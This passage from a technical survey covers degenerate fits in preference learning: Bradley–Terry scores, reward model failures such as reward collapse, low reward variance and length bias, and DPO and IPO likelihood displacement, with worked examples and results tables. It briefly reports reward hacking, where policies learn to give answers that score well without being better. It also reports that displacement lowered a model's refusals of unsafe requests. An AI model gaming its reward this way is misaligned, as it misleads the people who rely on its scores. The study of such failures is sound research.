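These guarantees assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true. When it is false, the best scores also depend on how often people compare each pair. Suppose readers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 75% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, A leads B by 0.756, as before. With the same preferences but no comparisons between A and C, the lead is 1.10. If almost all the comparisons are between A and C, with the rest divided equally between the other two pairs, the lead is about 0.55.

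More data brings the scores closer to the best available fit, but it can't make that fit accurate if the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of more data by constructing two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, only one of which followed the model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the errors in the scores fell to similarly low levels in both sets. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for those that didn't.

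Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the model holds exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources. The correct score of an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing one. One easy way to meet this condition is to have a strong language model write all the winners and a weak one all the losers. But the score then measures how much an answer resembles the strong model's writing, including any habits that don't improve the answer. So a perfect fit to the Bradley–Terry model is no evidence that the scores reflect anyone's judgement. Independence clearly fails when someone makes each winner by editing the loser, and the researchers suggest treating such data with suspicion.

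### Answers that readers compare only once

The discussion of comparison graphs so far assumes that the same options appear in many comparisons, which is often not true of data for training language models. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 prompts, each with two answers that one person compares once. The comparison graph consists of 1,000 separate arrows. If each answer has its own score, each winner's lead over the losing answer is infinite, and the model can't score a new answer.

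Reward models avoid this because they compute scores from shared features. In the simplest case, the score is a weight times the answer's length. Suppose the two answers always differ by a hundred words and the longer one wins 700 of 1,000 comparisons. The best-fitting weight is then ln(7/3), or about 0.85, per hundred words. The weight is finite because the shorter answer won the other 300 comparisons, which count as upsets even though they involve different prompts.

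With several features, let z be the winner's feature values minus the loser's in a comparison. By the separation theory, finite best weights exist unless some weights w make w·z at least zero in every comparison and positive in at least one. The weights are unique if the differences z span the feature space. Feature weights can therefore be infinite or undetermined, just as scores can in the ordinary model.

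A feature's weight becomes infinite if answers with the feature always beat answers without it. Suppose that in 5 of the 1,000 comparisons only one answer cites a source, and that answer wins every time. The best weight for citing a source is then infinite, whatever happened in the other 995 comparisons. A weight is undetermined if its feature never differs between two compared answers. For example, if both answers to a prompt are always in the same language, the comparisons provide no evidence about which language readers prefer.

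More features make separation more likely. If there are at least as many features as comparisons, and the differences z are linearly independent, some weights give every winner a lead of exactly 1. Scaling up those weights brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, even if the readers answered at random. Large neural networks can often fit their training comparisons this closely, which is one source of overfitting.

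Pukdee and colleagues therefore define connectivity relative to the kind of model. For two score functions that the model could learn, they take the average squared disagreement about how far one answer leads the other in each compared pair, and divide it by the variance of the difference between the functions on the test answers. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all choices of the two functions. If it is close to zero, two functions can agree almost perfectly on the training comparisons and still score the test answers differently. When every option has its own score, connectivity reduces to the spectral gap of the comparison graph. When the score is a weighted sum of features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

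They measure accuracy as the share of pairs in the right order. Their bound on it depends on connectivity and on the size of the true leads, which they call margins. Pairs with large true leads are easier to order because a moderate error won't reverse the lead. In simulations with 16 items, spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order made the learned order more accurate, especially when there were few comparisons. Low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but accuracy could also be poor when connectivity was high. Choosing the losing answers to increase connectivity helped only when the true leads were already large.

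Large gaps between scores make upsets rare, which can make the order easier to learn but the size of the gaps harder to estimate. An infinite score may not matter to someone who only wants to pick the better of two answers.

To test these ideas on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, using features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four on prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions, with labels from another reward model:

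| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, which probably explains their low connectivity to general instructions. SHP did better than both despite its smaller margin, which supports the claim that connectivity matters. But PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from other differences between them.

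The learned margins are also weaker evidence than the true leads in the theory. If they are on the usual Bradley–Terry scale, margins of about 10 imply near-certainty, which accuracies of 74% to 82% can't justify. This may be because the training data were close to separable, in which case the size of the margin would depend partly on when training stopped.

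## Neural reward models that stop distinguishing answers

A large neural network can fit almost any set of training comparisons, so its scores depend on how developers train it as well as on what readers preferred. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) builds reward models in the usual way, by replacing the last layer of a trained language model with one that outputs a single number and fitting the result to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

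In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), another language model, the policy, writes answers and the reward model scores them. Each update makes higher-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. The scores can fail in four ways: they may follow the same pattern for every prompt, depend on single comparisons, be too close together to guide the updates, or track length and style instead of quality.

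### The same scores for every prompt

Some developers ask people to rank several answers to a prompt and then train a reward model on every pair in the ranking. According to Zhu and colleagues, Song and colleagues found in 2023 that in the last phase of such training, the model's scores followed the same pattern for open-ended prompts as for closed-ended ones. Song and colleagues called this reward collapse.

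To see why, let r_1 to r_n be the scores of n answers, ranked from best to worst. Training maximizes

Σ_{i<j} U(r_i − r_j),

where U is a function that increases with the lead. For the Bradley–Terry model, U is the logarithm of σ, the logistic function. A full ranking contains no upsets, so the best scores would be infinite unless something limits them. Suppose they have to lie between 0 and 1.

A flexible enough network can choose the scores for each prompt separately. The best scores then depend only on n and U, because neither the prompt nor the text of the answers appears in the sum. If U is strictly concave, meaning that each further increase in a lead adds less than the one before, only one set of scores is best. Every prompt with n ranked answers therefore gets the same n scores.

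With four answers, the best gets 1 and the worst gets 0. By symmetry the middle two get 1 − a and a, and the sum is

2U(a) + 2U(1 − a) + U(1 − 2a) + U(1).

For the Bradley–Terry model, the slope of this sum at a = 0 is 1 − 4σ(−1), or about −0.08. The sum is concave, so any positive a makes it smaller. The best scores are therefore 1 for the top two answers and 0 for the bottom two, even though the reader ranked all four without a tie. The ties disappear if the allowed range is wider than ln 3, or about 1.10. Between 0 and 5, for example, the best scores are 5, 3.4, 1.6 and 0.

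Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of Australia and gets one right answer and three wrong ones, while another asks for a poem and gets four that decline steadily in quality. After long enough training, both sets of answers score 5, 3.4, 1.6 and 0, though the three wrong capitals deserve nearly equal scores. The model ranks the answers correctly, so it isn't trivial, but it is degenerate because the gaps between scores come from U and the allowed range, not from the readers, who only ranked the answers.

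Song and colleagues proposed choosing U according to the prompt. The best scores between 0 and 1 for four answers show how much this choice matters:

| U(x) | Best scores |
|---|---|
| x | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| log x | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 |
| −1/x | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 |

As the number of answers grows, the first function puts half of the rewards at each end of the scale, the second crowds them towards the ends, and the third spaces them evenly. A developer could therefore use x for questions with right and wrong answers and −1/x for open-ended requests. Song and colleagues reported that choosing the function by prompt in this way made the collapse much milder in their experiments.

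Their method lets scores differ between types of prompt, but someone has to decide which type each prompt is. U still determines the gaps between scores. If only one of four proposed capitals is right, U(x) = x also gives a wrong one the top score. Learning the real gaps would require asking readers how much better each answer is, or asking enough readers about the same pair to estimate how often each answer wins.

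### Pairs that people compare only once

However, at most one person usually labels each comparison, as Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. Zhu and colleagues use a three-option example to show how a single label can distort both the reward model and the policy.

The true scores of options 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and 0. People compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Option 3 has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, its best-fitting score is infinitely higher than option 1's. A policy that maximizes only the learned score then always picks option 3 and gets a true score of 0 instead of 1.

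More data doesn't necessarily help if some pairs stay rare. Suppose each of n comparisons has a 1/n chance of being between options 1 and 3. There is about a 37% chance that exactly one comparison is between those two, and about a 10% chance that this happens and option 3 wins. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any n above 500, the expected log loss on new comparisons can be arbitrarily large with a probability of at least 9%.

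Developers often limit this problem by stopping training early. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that a reward model's loss on test comparisons could rise after one epoch (one pass through the training data). To explain why stopping early helps, Zhu and colleagues work out a single gradient step from equal scores. Each option's score moves in proportion to its wins minus its losses. If option 1 beats option 2 by 731 to 269 and loses once to option 3, the scores are proportional to 461, −462 and 1, so option 1 ranks first.

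This protects the policy from favouring an option that won by luck, but it makes the scores depend on how often people compared each option. An option that won 60 of 100 comparisons has a net score of 20 and ranks above one that won all 10 of its comparisons. Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as a penalty on rarely seen options, but it pulls their scores towards the middle. In the example, option 3 is well above option 2 after beating option 1 only once.

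Their own method, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. A label starts at 1 if the first answer won and 0 if the second did. After each epoch, the program replaces it with

(1 − β) × (old label) + β × (model's probability that the first answer wins).

With β = 0.7, a label of 1 becomes 0.72 if the model gives that answer a 60% chance of winning. When a pair has many comparisons, the scores match the observed win rate before the labels change much, but when it has few, the labels move towards 50% before the scores change much.

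Zhu and colleagues also analyse a simplified version of the method and prove that it can settle at only one point, where the lead is zero and the label is one half. That would make the model trivial if training ran long enough, even for pairs with a thousand comparisons. But in the simplified version, the label for a loss is always one minus the label for a win. In the full method, this stops being true once the labels move, because both labels then move towards the same predicted probability.

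Under the update rule itself, the result is less drastic. Take a model whose score is a weighted sum of features, starting from zero weights w. Let α be the step size for the weights, p_i the model's probability for comparison i, and z_i the difference between the two answers' features. If the steps are small, comparison i changes the weights in proportion to α(label − p_i)z_i, while its label changes in proportion to −β(label − p_i). When training comes to rest, every label equals p_i. Adding up all the changes then gives

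(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − p_i) z_i = (β/α) w,

where y_i is the original label. This is exactly the condition for the lowest average log loss with a ridge penalty of strength β/α. So in this simple case, iterative data smoothing is another way to apply an old remedy. With β/α = 0.1, the ratio in Zhu and colleagues' own simulation, the three options end up at about 0.40, −0.40 and 0.01. The lucky option no longer wins, but the well-measured lead of option 1 over option 2 shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8.

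For large networks, the equivalence is only a rough guide, and the evidence comes from experiments. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogues, using comparisons relabelled by a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the test loss under data smoothing kept falling. When they trained a small policy using these reward models, the true reward eventually fell with the ordinary model but kept growing with the smoothed one.

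The labels in this experiment were generated to follow the Bradley–Terry model, but real readers' choices may not follow it. After each epoch, Zhu and colleagues also returned to the checkpoint that did best on separate validation data, because bad updated labels could harm the model. Their runs therefore combined smoothing with a form of early stopping.

### Scores too close together to teach

A policy can learn very slowly from a reward model that ranks answers perfectly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to low reward variance, which means that the scores vary little across the answers the policy is likely to write. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers, while accuracy does not depend on the size of these differences.

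Policy gradient methods change the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average score fastest. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer y has its own adjustable number, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities π(y). If r̄ is the average score, the average rises with the number for y at the rate

π(y)(r(y) − r̄).

An answer therefore becomes more likely if it scores above average. To get the size of the whole gradient, we square these rates and add them up. Since π(y)² is never more than π(y), the sum is at most

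Σ_y π(y)(r(y) − r̄)²,

which is the reward variance. The gradient can't be longer than the standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose the policy writes two answers equally often. If they score 1 and 0, the rates are 0.25 and −0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the rates are 0.005 and −0.005. Both pairs of scores rank the answers the same way, but the second gradient is 50 times smaller.

Razin and colleagues prove that a gradient that starts small also grows slowly, because the higher derivatives are small too. With exact gradients and very small steps, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Other things equal, a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time 10 times longer. The result holds for any reward, including the true one, and applies to policies that generate one token at a time.

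They also show that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can train the simpler policy, which has one number per answer, faster than a perfect one can. The perfect model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate model ranks most answers in the wrong order but scores one good answer much higher than the rest, so the policy quickly learns to write it.

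The best reward model for training also depends on the policy being trained. A reward model that scores one excellent answer above all the others works well if the policy already produces that answer sometimes, but if the policy almost never produces it, all its likely answers get the same score and the policy has nothing to learn from.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, with some between answers that the policy had written (on-policy) and the rest between answers from the UltraFeedback collection (off-policy). They also made a perfectly accurate model with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale:

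| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate but squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, even training on the true reward itself was slower than training on one of the learned models. After one epoch, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and the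 negative ones partly reflect the squeezed model, which the experimenters built to be accurate and slow.

Accuracy mattered more in longer runs. With the learned models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy learned to give answers that scored well without being better, which is known as reward hacking. Policies trained with more accurate models also usually reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

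The pattern also appeared with four public reward models, which scored from 65 to 91 on RewardBench, a test of accuracy. The reward model that worked best depended on the policy being trained, and it was not always the most accurate one. The least accurate model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but these gains didn't carry over to the true reward. Pukdee and colleagues cite two other papers from 2025 that also found high-variance rewards more effective for training language models.

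### What rescaling can restore

The simplest way to increase the variance is to multiply every score by a constant. A factor of c multiplies the variance by c² and the reward gradient by c, without changing the order of any two answers. If the penalty for leaving the reference model grows by the same factor, the only effect is larger steps. If the penalty stays the same, the policy can also move further from the reference model.

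Suppose readers prefer one answer to another 9 times in 10, and a reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Multiplying the scores by 110 widens the gap from 0.02 to 2.20, which gives the better answer a 90% chance of being preferred in the Bradley–Terry model. This works because the reward model ordered the answers correctly and only the scale was wrong. If both answers score 0.50, no factor will separate them. If the reward model ordered them by chance or by length, a larger factor makes the policy learn that order faster.

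A small spread in a reward model's scores is a different fault from an uninformative ordering, and its effect depends on the method that uses the scores. Best-of-N sampling generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so it uses only the order. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, however close its scores are.

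Rescaling works less well in practice than these examples suggest, because training programs estimate the gradient from a sample of answers. When the variance is low, random error can dominate the estimate, and multiplying the scores enlarges the error along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change the pattern of their results. Sampling more answers per prompt would reduce the error, and they suggest combining this with more careful rescaling.

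Reward models can still differ in variance when their scores are on a common scale. A model may score excellent answers far above gibberish but give nearly equal scores to the answers that a competent policy writes. Multiplying its scores by a constant doesn't correct this imbalance, but training on comparisons between the policy's own answers can. This is presumably why the models with more on-policy training had higher variance in the experiment.

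### Scores that follow length and style

Scores can also be well spread and agree with most comparisons because they track something other than quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* examines this with four features a program can count: characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and asterisks marking bold text.

Length has received the most attention. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) was an early study of the correlation between length and reward in RLHF. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares an older reward model, based on the DeBERTa network, with recent ones on mathematics questions, where a solution's length can vary while its answer stays correct. The DeBERTa model scored padded solutions, which averaged 477 words, higher than the shorter versions, while recent models sometimes scored them lower.

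Penalizing length is no more informative than rewarding it, since either can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. But a longer answer may contain more useful information, and *One Bias After Another* cites work from 2025 that explains much of the length effect this way. The paper therefore aims to remove score differences due to length only between equally correct answers.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows why the more general aim can backfire. One correction it tests fits a smooth curve of score against length across all answers, then subtracts the curve from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation became stronger for three of the four recent reward models, which now scored shorter answers higher. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics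 problems, it became stronger for all four, which scored longer answers higher. In two of the AlpacaEval tests, the correction also made best-of-N selection worse.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another has answers of 500 and 600 words that both score 3. Score and length are correlated across the four answers, but length makes no difference to the score within either prompt. The best-fitting line for score against length rises by 0.47 per hundred words. Subtracting it removes the overall correlation, but the shorter answer to each prompt now scores 0.47 higher than the longer one. Best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same prompt, so the correction has introduced a bias toward shorter answers.

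Other methods act during training. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses two of them. The first balances the sample so that longer answers no longer have a built-in advantage. The second treats the total score as

quality + ρ × length,

and includes the length term in the loss, so that the network has less reason to learn it as part of quality. In the earlier example, where the answer with a hundred extra words won 70% of comparisons, setting ρ to 0.85 per hundred words accounts for all of its advantage, and the quality scores can be equal.

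That is the right result if readers were only impressed by length, but not if the longer answers were more complete. Ordinary comparisons can't show which explanation is correct, so the choice of ρ partly determines what counts as quality. Comparisons where only the length changes, such as the padded mathematics solutions, provide the missing evidence.

### Which constraints help with which failure

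Developers use several general-purpose constraints when they train reward models, and none of them prevents all four failures:

| Constraint | Same scores for every prompt | Overfitting to single comparisons | Small spread | Length and style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Only if readers report gaps | Can make it worse | Helps | No |
| Early stopping | Delays it | Helps | Can make it worse | No |
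| Ensemble | No | Helps if the data differ | Can help | Rarely |
| Length control | No | No | No | Helps with length |
| Centring | No | No | No | No |

A margin m changes the loss on each comparison from −log σ(lead) to −log σ(lead − m), so the winner needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. For a pair with a 3 to 1 record, a margin of 1 raises the lead that minimizes the loss from 1.10 to 1.78. Razin and colleagues suggest that larger margins might increase reward variance. But after a single win, the winner's lead can still grow without limit. A fixed margin also does not prevent reward collapse, because it only changes U. If readers rate how much better each winner is, and the margin depends on their ratings, the scores can reflect real differences between answers.

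Early stopping prevents the network from fitting each prompt separately, so it delays reward collapse as well as overfitting. But it also gives the scores less time to move apart. And it doesn't keep the network from relying on length if length is one of the easier features to learn, since the network may learn it first.

An ensemble combines several reward models, usually by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. If each member trains on comparisons drawn at random with replacement, any given comparison will be missing from the data of about 37% of the members. Those members won't give the lucky third option in Zhu and colleagues' example a large lead, so taking the lowest score keeps that option's combined score down. If every member trains fully on the same data, they all make the same mistake.

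Razin and colleagues point out that ensembles can also make it less likely that all the scores are nearly equal. This protection is partial, because averaging a constant model with one whose scores have variance v gives scores with variance v/4. Averaging also doesn't help with collapse or a shared preference for length, since every member has the same fault. Razin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

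Centring makes the scores average zero, for example by adding a small penalty on (r_winner + r_loser)² for each comparison. This fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined and keeps the scores from drifting together to large positive or negative values. But the penalty is zero whenever the two scores are opposites, whether they are 0.01 and −0.01 or 10 and −10, so it sets no maximum or minimum for the gap between them. Centring therefore doesn't address the four failures, which all concern gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt.

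## Degenerate optima of direct preference optimization

Developers can inspect, rescale or discard a reward model's scores before using them to train a policy. DPO has no such step because it uses the language model's own probabilities as the scores. A degenerate fit therefore directly changes what the model writes.

### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

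average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the cost of moving away from the reference. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, summarize how DPO follows from this objective. For a single prompt, the argument has four steps:

1. Let π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.
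2. The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so π* is the best policy.
3. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
4. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The term β log Z is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels.

DPO puts the model being trained in place of π* and minimizes the log loss. If readers preferred answer A to answer C, the loss is

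−log σ(βρ), where ρ = log(π(A)/π(C)) − log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(C)).

The loss depends on the two probabilities only through their ratio. In the earlier example, where A falls from 30% to 3% and C from 10% to 0.1%, ρ is 2.30, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585. Raising A to 60% and lowering C to 2% would give the same ρ and loss, but would leave 38% of the probability on other answers instead of nearly 97%.

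Whether A becomes more likely depends on how the answers share parameters. If each answer had its own parameter, as in the simplest softmax policy, a training step on this pair would raise A's parameter, lower C's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so A would become more likely. In a neural network, a step that increases the ratio of A's probability to C's also changes the probabilities of many other answers, and A can become less likely.

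### Pairs with a one-sided record

Suppose readers always prefer A to C. The Bradley–Terry model then requires an infinite reward gap between them, and the best policy never produces C. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) points out that this holds however strong the penalty β is for moving away from the reference model. A larger β should keep the policy closer to that model, but an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite.

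Readers rarely agree completely, but if they compare a pair only once, the only recorded preference favors one response. This is the same separation problem as in the Bradley–Terry model, except that it involves probabilities instead of scores.

Fisch and colleagues work out what happens when no answer appears in more than one pair and the model can set each answer's probability freely. The loss approaches its minimum exactly when every rejected answer's probability goes to zero while every preferred answer keeps some positive probability, however small. Some optimal policies therefore almost never produce the preferred answers. β affects how quickly training approaches such a policy, but not where it ends. For the loss on a pair to fall to 0.001, ρ has to reach 6.9 when β is 1 and 69 when β is 0.1.

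Early stopping or a penalty can keep a separate reward model's scores finite on such pairs. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues considered the learned reward model an important source of regularization and warned that without it DPO may converge to a policy that always gives the same answer.

### A finite target for every pair

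Azar and colleagues proposed a replacement, identity preference optimization (IPO). They start from a general objective that rewards a policy for Ψ(q), where q is the chance that its answer beats a comparison answer and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. The objective keeps the usual KL penalty, now with strength τ. Setting Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) turns the Bradley–Terry probabilities back into score differences and gives the RLHF objective. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q instead. Raising the win rate from 99% to 99.9% then increases Ψ by only 0.009, compared with 2.3 under the logarithm, and Ψ can't exceed 1.

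*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the result as RLHF with an unusual reward, the chance that an answer beats one drawn from the reference model. As with DPO, one can minimize a loss on the comparisons directly. The IPO loss is

(ρ − 1/(2τ))².

With τ = 0.1, the target for ρ is 5. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, reaching this target makes the preferred answer about 148 times as likely as the rejected one, and raising that ratio further would not reduce the loss.

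When readers compare a pair several times and A wins a share p of the comparisons, the squared errors balance at ρ = (2p − 1)/(2τ). DPO's best value is log(p/(1 − p))/β. With both settings at 0.1, these are:

| A's win rate | Best ρ under IPO | Best ρ under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 4 | 22.0 |
| 100% | 5 | infinite |

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a small synthetic problem, where DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

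The drawback is that IPO sets the same target for every pair with a single judgement. A correct answer should beat a dangerous one by more than a good paragraph beats a slightly clumsier one, but the target is 5 in both cases. IPO also penalizes a lead that is too large. If the model's other training gives a pair a ρ of 12, the loss is 49, the same as for a ρ of −2, which puts the pair in the wrong order.

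With a fixed target, adding a comparison that transitivity already implies can also reduce the best answer's lead. Suppose readers prefer A to B and B to C, and the reference model treats all three alike. IPO gives each pair a ρ of 5, so A leads C by 10. If a reader then confirms that A is better than C, the three targets of 5 conflict. The best compromise is a lead of 3.3 for each neighbouring pair, which reduces A's lead over C to 6.7. Fisch and colleagues prove that in a chain of n answers, the best leads the worst by n − 1 times the target without the implied comparisons, and by 2(n − 1)/n times the target with all of them. With a target of 5, the lead with all comparisons included stays below 10 however long the chain is.

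### A model that learns to repeat one word

IPO limits how far the ratio of two answers' probabilities moves from the reference model's ratio. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that it doesn't limit how far each answer's own probability moves, so both answers can still become unlikely.

Fisch and colleagues show how this happens in a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a weight and picks every word of an answer independently in proportion to these weights. Suppose the vocabulary has four words with equal weights, the preferred answer is "add more salt" and the rejected one is "add more sugar". The words "add" and "more" appear in both, so they have no effect on the ratio. Each training step raises the weight of "salt" and lowers the weight of "sugar" by the same factor. If u is the weight of "salt", the weight of "sugar"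 is 1/u and the other two stay at 1:

| u | "add more salt" | "add more sugar" | "salt salt salt" | DPO loss (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.693 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.55% | 8.8% | 0.223 |
| 10 | 0.56% | 0.0056% | 56% | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.0094% | under 0.000001% | 94% | 0.0001 |

The loss keeps decreasing while the probability of the preferred answer falls nearly to zero. IPO with a target of 5 would stop at u = 12.2, where "add more salt" has a probability of 0.42%, about a quarter of its starting value.

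The general proof is short. Let both answers have n words, and let Δ list how many more times each word appears in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. Every gradient step adds a positive multiple of Δ to the logarithms of the weights. Since these start at zero, they always equal tΔ for some t that grows during training. Let c be the word counts of the preferred answer. The sum of all the weights is at least as large as the biggest one, so the log probability of the preferred answer is at most

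t(c·Δ − n max Δ).

Each of the answer's n words contributes at most max Δ to c·Δ, so the bracket can't be positive. If any word in the answer has a smaller difference than the maximum, the bracket is negative and the upper bound falls with every step.

The proof shows that an upper bound on the probability falls. The probability itself can rise at first, as it does between the first two rows of the table, but the bound eventually forces it down. In the example, the bound is 1/u², which is 0.01% when u is 100, slightly above the actual probability of 0.0094%.

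Fisch and colleagues also prove that the answer consisting only of the word with the largest difference gains probability relative to the preferred answer. The problem is worst when the two answers are nearly the same, because most of the preferred answer's words then have a difference of zero. Stopping training early helps with such pairs, but it leaves the model undertrained on pairs whose answers are very different.

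### Likelihood displacement in language models

A real language model takes word order into account, so it won't necessarily start repeating "salt". *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens instead, and uses the term likelihood displacement for training that lowers both the loss and the average log probability of the preferred answers. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

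Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, long answers, conflicts between training examples, or the round of ordinary fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues trained three models on a single prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

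| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | none |

The last row is benign because the probability went to other spellings of "yes". In the first row, training OLMo to prefer one way of disagreeing over another made it agree. Similar results appeared without the earlier fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO. Because the experiment used one prompt and one-token answers, neither answer length nor conflicts between examples can be the cause of these results.

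This happens because of how a language model computes its next token. The model summarizes the text so far in a hidden vector h, and each token has its own vector. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with h, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Training widens the gap between the scores of a preferred and a rejected token by moving h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. This also raises the score of every other token whose vector points in that direction.

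Even a one-dimensional example produces the effect. Suppose the tokens' positions on a scale of agreement are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" is 1 higher than "Never", so training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves h towards agreement. If the model starts with 90% on "No" and 5% on each of the others, moving h by 3 leaves "No" with 4%, "Never" with 0.01% and "Yes" with 96%. "No" is now 361 times as likely as "Never", up from 18 times, so the loss has fallen. The example holds the tokens' own vectors fixed, although training also adjusts them.

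For longer answers, Razin and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which training can adjust each hidden vector directly. Let H₊ be the sum of the hidden vectors at each position in the preferred answer, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected answer. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖².

The CHES score is higher when the model represents the two answers in similar ways, and the theory predicts that such pairs cause the most displacement. On the standard datasets UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other measures based on hidden vectors or shared tokens did not. This agrees with the bag-of-words result, although the CHES score measures similarity in the model's representations rather than overlap in wording.

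Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests using direct preference learning, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than the usual remedy at the time, which was to add a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answer's probability.

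### Keeping the preferred answer likely

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalizes the model when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. From the description by Richardson and colleagues, it replaces ρ in the DPO loss with

ρ − α max(0, log(π_ref(A)/π(A))),

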